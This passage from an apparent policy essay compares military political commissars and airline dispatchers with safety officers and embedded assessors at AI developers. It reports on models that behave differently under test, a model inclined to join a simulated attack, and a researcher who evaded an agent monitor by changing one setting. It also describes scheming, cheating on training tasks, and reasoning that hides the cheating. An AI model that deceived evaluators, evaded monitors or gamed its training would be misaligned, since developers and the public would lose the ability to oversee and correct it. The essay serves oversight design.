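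METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

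### What the critics want

Much of the criticism concerns whether assessors can talk freely with employees. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer would probably hesitate to bring Apollo a complaint about her manager's safety tests under this rule.

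Korbak, writing after his dismissal, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step, as OpenAI maintains. Mowshowitz, whose view is the fairest, says the assessors are good choices doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but that this is still not what Altman promised.

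The critics are right to care about informal contact. The commissar's greatest strength is that he lives with the unit and has staff who hear its gossip. An assessor who sees only the documents she requests has to know in advance what to ask for, and even the people who ran OpenAI's tests in May did not understand what they were seeing.

### Commissars with another employer

Like commissars, embedded assessors work beside the people they watch and report to somebody else. But their careers lie outside the organisation, which deals with Li's objection. A METR researcher's promotion does not depend on Altman. OpenAI can still decline to renew an assessment, refuse a request for access or reject a member of the team, so the assessors have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

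Embedded assessors have neither a vote nor a veto, so an assessor who finds a serious fault in a model can only report it. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which Apollo Research published in September 2026, warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

The lack of a veto may be right for now. An assessor who could block releases would share responsibility for them, and engineers might become more guarded around her. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also suggests a better way to use her knowledge. The SSC receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The SSC can halt a release but depends on management for its evidence. The assessors, who cannot halt a release, could give the committee evidence of their own if their findings arrive in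 time. Under the present terms, OpenAI could release a model in the fifth week of a six-week assessment, so the committee would do well to insist on reading the report before any release.

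## Where the military setting breaks the comparison

The PLA designed the commissar's post for an army that has to obey one party and may have to fight, and an AI developer does neither. The two settings also differ in what the second officer checks, how much time there is, who backs the post, whom it serves, how easily anyone can undo a mistake, and how much of the work the officer sees. Several of these differences make an exact copy of the commissar's post a poor choice for a developer, but the last is a reason to copy more of the PLA's system than developers have so far.

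### Loyalty and technical facts

A commissar checks a commander's conduct against the party line. The line may change, sometimes harming an officer who followed the old one, but the party can always tell the commissar what it currently is. A safety officer has no one to ask whether a new model will help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. She and the chief executive both have to find out, and the chief executive may be wrong in good faith.

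Test results can mislead both people who sign off on a model. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that can deceive, and can tell a test from real use, could appear harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus" that showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it. A safety officer who fully believed in the company's policy could have read those results and approved the model in good faith.

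Charnock and colleagues also describe what an expert can find. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitor no longer covered it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so commitment to safety alone would not have revealed it.

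A second officer with strong technical judgement is more useful at an AI developer than in an army, but one chosen for allegiance is almost no use there. Even the Chinese navy now expects its commissars to understand operations, although Medill National Security Zone's *Political commissars are a mainstay of the Chinese navy* cites a report suggesting that the extra training may also strengthen the party's control.

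Trotsky's problem was that the Bolsheviks needed the skills of officers whose aims they distrusted and whose work they could barely judge. An AI developer that lets models write its code and run its experiments has much the same problem with those models. That problem doesn't exist between the chief executive and the safety officer, so the safety officer would do better to direct most of her suspicion at the models.

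### Minutes, days and the airline rule

A company can usually postpone a release by two days, but it may have to act within the hour when a model is already doing harm. It therefore needs one rule for decisions that can wait, another for urgent ones, and a clear way to tell which applies. The PLA's emergency exception is too vague to copy for this purpose.

American airlines have a clearer arrangement. Under the rules in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, a flight's captain and its dispatcher, who follows the flight from the ground, are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing it. If either thinks the flight cannot operate safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or change the plan, so the flight leaves only if both are satisfied.

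The captain is in command during the flight. In an emergency that requires immediate action, he may depart from normal procedures and regulations as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of such an emergency must tell the captain, find out what he has decided and have the decision recorded. She can declare an emergency and act alone only if she cannot reach him. FAA (2010), a legal interpretation from the Federal Aviation Administration, confirms that she may not declare one against his judgement. Whoever declares the emergency must send the agency a written report of any departure from the rules, within ten days if it was the dispatcher or within ten days of returning to base if it was the captain.

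Airlines thus have something like dual command while an aircraft is on the ground and a single commander while it is in the air. Everyone can tell whether the aircraft is flying, so nobody has to argue about which arrangement applies.

An AI developer could use the moment of release in the same way, with joint approval before it and faster powers afterwards. But it should not reserve the power to act alone for one person, as aviation does for the captain. The captain has the controls and cannot simply stop an aircraft in mid-air, whereas switching off a model by mistake is usually safer than leaving it running by mistake. Either the chief executive or the safety officer should therefore be able to switch it off alone, then explain the decision to the board in writing within ten days. Restarting the model should require both of them. If hospitals depend on the model, a sudden shutdown could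 hurt people, so the company would need to arrange a fallback in advance.

Commercial pressure can affect joint decisions in aviation too. According to the FAA's *AC 120-101*, a guidance document for airlines, accident investigators recommended that the agency tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. A developer could similarly forbid its sales and product teams to contact the safety officer about launch dates while she is reviewing a model.

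### What waiting costs

Waiting is less harmful for a company than for an army under fire, but it still does some harm. If a developer expects to stay ahead of its rivals for three months, a two-week review uses up about 15 percent of that lead. Some customers will move to a competitor, which may be less careful. Waiting also hurts people outside the company if the model would have protected them.

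Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would help hospitals find security flaws and so prevent ten break-ins a week, but has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that would let criminals carry out 1,000 break-ins. If a two-week review has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault if it exists, it prevents 25 break-ins on average (5 percent of 1,000, halved). The delay allows 20 break-ins that the model would have prevented, so the review is just worth doing.

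Suppose a four-week review would raise the chance of finding the fault to 60 percent. It would prevent 30 break-ins on average, but the delay would allow 40, so the longer review would be worse than no review.

A cautious safety officer might still choose the four weeks, since few people would connect her with the break-ins that the model could have prevented. She should therefore have to estimate the harm of waiting, as well as the risk of release, whenever she asks for more time. Giving the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can also make waiting less harmful.

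Overall, the slower pace makes a second officer more useful at a developer than on a warship. Without the pressure of combat, she can also waste time more easily.

### Who stands behind the officer

The party gives a commissar much of his influence. An officer who gets a bad report from his commissar cannot move to a rival navy.

A safety officer gets her authority mainly from the company she is supposed to restrain. Its leaders can rewrite the policy that gives her a veto, or narrow a promise without formally withdrawing it. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

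People at an AI company, on the other hand, can resign, join a competitor or speak to the press. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October published their letter a week after the first news reports. OpenAI replied the next morning that it had dismissed them after a thorough investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

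The two sides still disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR. Korbak, one of the three, says the company told him in person, but not in writing, that his communication with METR was the reason. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but they know there is a dispute and can ask OpenAI about it, which they cannot do when a commissar disappears from public view.

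Being able to leave protects a well-known researcher much more than a junior employee with a mortgage or a work visa. Unless the law supports her, a second officer is on balance less useful at an AI developer than in the PLA, because she has weaker backing. The airline dispatcher again has an advantage, because his share of responsibility is set by federal regulations, which an airline that is losing money cannot rewrite to get its flights out on time.

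### People without a seat

The party appoints the commissar, promotes him and relies on him to protect its hold on the army. If he fails, the party is likely to notice. But many of the people a safety officer should protect do not know that she exists. Hugging Face had no representative at OpenAI when the company's engineers resumed the tests that led to the attack. Patients whose hospital records are stolen with a model's help have no representative at the developer either.

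Putting a commissar in a company does not solve this, as China's merchant fleet shows. CMSI, a research institute at the U.S. Naval War College, reports that political commissars help manage the crews of oceangoing merchant ships, particularly those of state-owned firms. Their authority peaked during the Cultural Revolution, and CMSI refers to years of "problematic implementation". A merchant ship's commissar works in a business, much as a safety officer does, but he represents the party, and nobody aboard represents the fishermen whose boats the ship might run down.

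Serving outsiders also makes the safety officer's instructions less clear. A commissar who is unsure what the party wants can ask his superiors, but the safety officer has to weigh the interests of many outsiders, most of whom she cannot consult. If the company builds a model that finds security flaws, for example, a hospital may want it released at once, while a small business that cannot fix its computers quickly may want the company to wait.

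The difference makes the officer more necessary, because she may be the only person involved in the release whose job is to consider these people, but it also makes her easier to ignore. She needs a way to reach someone outside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework only 10 percent for sharing information with industry peers and governments, because the framework mentioned them only as sources of advice. OpenAI has since been more open in at least one case, when it told the White House about Astra. Charnock and colleagues propose a more dependable route for the findings of outside assessors. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if the company failed to deal with them. A safety officer could use the same route.

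### What someone can still undo

A release is often harder to reverse than an order, but how much harder depends on what the company releases.

| Decision | What someone can still do afterwards | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering troops to advance | Recall them, if the order reaches them in time | Deaths, and the enemy's knowledge of the attack |
| Using a model inside the company | Stop it or remove its access | Damage it has already done, including to outside systems |
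| Offering a model on the company's own computers | Restrict it or switch it off | Attacks that users have already carried out with it |
| Publishing the model's files | Publish a warning or a safer version | The spread of copies, including copies that users have altered |

Suppose a fault in a model causes ten harmful incidents a week, and the developer notices it after three weeks. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off after 30 incidents. If the developer has published the model's files and people keep using them at the same rate for a year, there will be 520 incidents, about 17 times as many.

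Whether a model is hosted or published as files could easily decide whether a veto is worthwhile. In the earlier example, with an independent safety officer and five unsafe models in every hundred, the veto was worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model did at least about 7.5 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. A fault that did five times as much harm in a hosted model would fall below that threshold. In published files, the same fault would do about 87 times as much and be above it, if holding back a safe model did the same harm in both cases.

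Published model files can also become more dangerous without further action by the developer. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests retesting models when they gain new tools or when outside developments, such as better software for running AI agents, let users get more out of them. If a hosted model does badly in such a test, the developer can change it. If published files do badly, the developer would mainly learn how serious its mistake had been.

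A second signature is therefore most useful before a company publishes a model's files, and the officer signing has to consider what others may later build with them. With a hosted model, the officer's continuing power to restrict it may matter more than the signature at release.

### Why coverage favours the PLA

The PLA's system is stronger than a release veto in one important respect, because its political officers see more of the work. As Allen and colleagues describe, they serve throughout the chain of command, and their work on morale and discipline lets them see the unit on ordinary days. A release veto applies only once, when the engineers have finished most of the work and the company may have promised the model to customers.

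*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that American drug companies must give regulators detailed plans and results before and during their trials. By contrast, most legal duties for AI companies begin when they release a system to the public, and governments generally know little about how companies use their models before then.

This leaves out some of the most dangerous work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Models inside a company may also have access to its code and computers that no customer would get.

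Even a careful test of the finished model may miss something that was visible during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. A scheming model would escape detection if it chose carefully when to misbehave and its developers could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. Apollo thinks signs of scheming may appear partway through training and then disappear. It says it is very uncertain about this, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to carry out training-run assessments itself. But checking the intermediate versions of a model would be prudent even if the chance of this happening were fairly small.

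### Sign-off from training to internal use

An AI developer could come closer to the PLA's coverage by requiring a safety officer's consent at several points in a model's development, but it couldn't sensibly require consent for everything. Suppose engineers make 40 changes a week to a model's training and each takes half a day to review. Reviewing them all would take 20 days of work, or four full-time reviewers. If only five of the changes are important enough to need consent, one person can review them in half a week.

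The first such decision comes before a large training run. The safety officer would approve a plan for monitoring the model, including who can halt the run and under what conditions. The team would need her consent again to use less monitoring than the plan required.

During the run, her staff would test checkpoints, the versions of the model that engineers save as training proceeds. AISI suggests testing when a model exceeds the best previous performance on general tests of ability. Apollo Research suggests also examining the training data and the tasks for which the model receives rewards. It would have developers record what they noticed during training and how they responded. If the model started to cheat on its tasks, for example, the record would show whether the engineers had repaired the faulty task or added examples of good behaviour and carried on.

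Before employees could use the model, the safety officer would approve its access to the company's systems. She would need to know which tools it could use, whether it could reach the internet, and whether anyone would notice if it went beyond its task. A model that only answered questions might need little review, but giving it permission to change the company's code would require a new decision, as would restarting work after an incident. Under a similar rule, an American airline that knows of hazardous conditions must restrict or suspend flights until those conditions are corrected.

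One safety officer could not follow all of this herself. An AI developer could place deputies in its main research teams, much as the PLA puts political officers in its smaller units. A deputy might be allowed to pause a risky experiment for one day while the safety officer examined it. These pauses would be much less disruptive than giving every deputy a permanent veto, and she would learn of problems before anyone had planned a launch.

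Other industries already have continuous oversight. Charnock and colleagues write that American slaughterhouses may not process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. Nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each, and bank examiners keep a permanent presence at the largest banks. The slaughterhouse comes closest to continuous sign-off, because work must stop if the inspector is absent. But meat inspectors know from long experience what diseased meat looks like, whereas researchers are still working out how to recognise a scheming model.

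The extra reviews need not delay releases much. Apollo observes that testing a finished model holds up its release, while outsiders can examine a training run as it proceeds. Requiring the safety officer's consent costs more than examining the run, because thousands of computers may sit idle while she decides. The company could let ordinary training continue during a review and stop it only for a serious warning or when the next step would give the model access to something new.

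### Fear and concealment

Constant oversight also changes how people behave. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around outside assessors or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. They add that employees may tell an on-site assessor about concerns they have never raised with their managers. A deputy who worked with the same engineers every day could have either effect.

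Whether engineers spoke openly to the deputies would depend largely on what happened to the first one who admitted a mistake. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote that the company's communications about them were making colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Forlini. That fear could spread quickly in a company with deputies in every team, and the deputies would then hear less than an outsider who visited once a year.

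The PLA involves political officers in promotions and punishments, which makes it harder for people to be open with them. An AI developer's safety deputies should have no say in engineers' pay, promotion or discipline, and the company should not punish anyone for promptly reporting an honest mistake. It would still have to act against people who deliberately hid a danger, but someone other than the deputy who had relied on their openness should investigate them.

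Engineers might also learn to remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. Suppose a deputy has to approve a checkpoint on Thursday and finds on Tuesday that the model's written reasoning contains plans to cheat. The engineers could look for the fault in training that encouraged the cheating, which might take weeks. Or they could train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning and have its reasoning look cleaner by Thursday. Apollo warns that if a developer does this often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model directly on how its reasoning looks. The model may still cheat, but its reasoning may no longer show it.

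Frequent sign-offs could make this worse, since every deadline gives the engineers another reason to choose the quicker repair. The deputy should therefore approve how they respond to a warning, as well as the test result that follows. She should also keep some tests hidden from the engineers, so that they cannot train the model to pass them. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this kind of correction is acceptable.

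The opposite danger is that the deputy becomes too friendly with the team. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about outside assessors who stay for a long time, and suggest rotating them or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. However, a newcomer may need months to understand a team's systems. A developer with several deputies could rotate them at different times, so that each new one could learn from someone who already knew the systems.
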